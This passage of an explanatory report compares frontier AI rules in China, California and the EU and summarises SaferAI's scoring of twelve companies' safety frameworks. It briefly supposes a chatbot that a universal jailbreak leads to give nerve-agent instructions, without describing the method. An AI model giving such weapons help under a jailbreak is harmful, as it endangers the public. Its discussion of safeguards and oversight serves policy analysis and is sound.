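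The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later in August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Some requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

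The Commission also reacted to the summer's break-ins. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a spokesperson said it was high time developers got their most advanced models under control, and the Commission is building secure environments to test such models itself. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A request for information can lead to an investigation, but it is not a finding that a company broke the law.

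### One model, three sets of rules

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a chatbot using more computing power than California's threshold and wants to offer it in all three places. The table lists the main things the developer would need.

| | China | California | EU, under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Three question banks, a keyword library, records of checks on training data | A public framework and a public report on the model | A framework and a Model Report for the AI Office, with public summaries where necessary |
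| Tests | At least 90% clean answers, at least 95% refusals on one bank and at most 5% on another | Those the developer's framework calls for | Up-to-date tests of the four risks, normally with outside evaluators |
| Timing | New safety assessment after important updates | Report published by the release date | Framework settled two weeks before release, Model Report normally sent by the release date |
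| Later duties | Monthly updates to the question banks, weekly updates to the keywords | Incidents reported within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Incidents reported within 2 to 15 days, Model Report updated every six months for the most capable models |

Suppose a model passes all three parts of the Chinese test: it gives 940 clean answers out of 1,000, refuses 291 of 300 forbidden questions and wrongly refuses 9 of 300 permitted ones. The developer's experts then find a universal jailbreak that gets detailed instructions for a nerve agent. The Chinese scores would not have revealed this weakness. California would require the developer to summarise its assessment honestly and follow its own framework, which might or might not forbid the release. The EU's Code would require the developer to fix the problem before release if the risk was unacceptable by the developer's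 own criteria.

A second model resists every attempt to get help with weapons, but tells ethnic jokes and argues for an end to one-party rule in China. It would fail the Chinese test if it produced such content often enough. None of this would violate California's law. In the EU, the developer would have to consider whether the hateful content posed a systemic risk, but could probably conclude that it didn't.

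The Californian and European documents overlap so much that a developer can write one framework for both. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model text that draws mainly on the EU's Code and also on SB 53. That text and the tests behind it would help little with China's question banks.

### How far developers' commitments match

California and the EU both rely on developers' own frameworks, so the laws' effect depends on what the companies put in them. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scoring each on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

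Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so even Anthropic lacked commitments that its competitors had made.

| Area | Median score | Score with every company's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
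| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The companies' frameworks are more alike in the risks they cover than in what they commit to doing. They tend to concentrate on known risks such as weapons and cyber attacks, and most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks nobody has yet identified. For loss of control, the frameworks typically described research plans instead of working measures. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, which the Code requires signatories to justify.

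Stelling and colleagues also found that many companies kept discretion over important decisions by using phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". Such wording leaves room for sensible changes as the technology develops, but under SB 53 it also protects a company from breaching its own commitments. The law may therefore encourage vaguer frameworks unless customers or European regulators demand more detail.

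The study assessed companies' written commitments, not what they did in practice, against a demanding standard that SaferAI chose. A careful developer with a short document would score badly, so the low scores don't mean that eleven or twelve companies were breaking the law. Several frameworks, including Anthropic's and xAI's, have also changed since, so the ranking may be out of date.

Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight developers against the EU Code's measures. It listed frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for the three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had helped draft China's content standard, which sets how many questions about subversion a chatbot must refuse, but neither had published a comparable account of how it would prevent a chatbot from helping to make a nerve agent.
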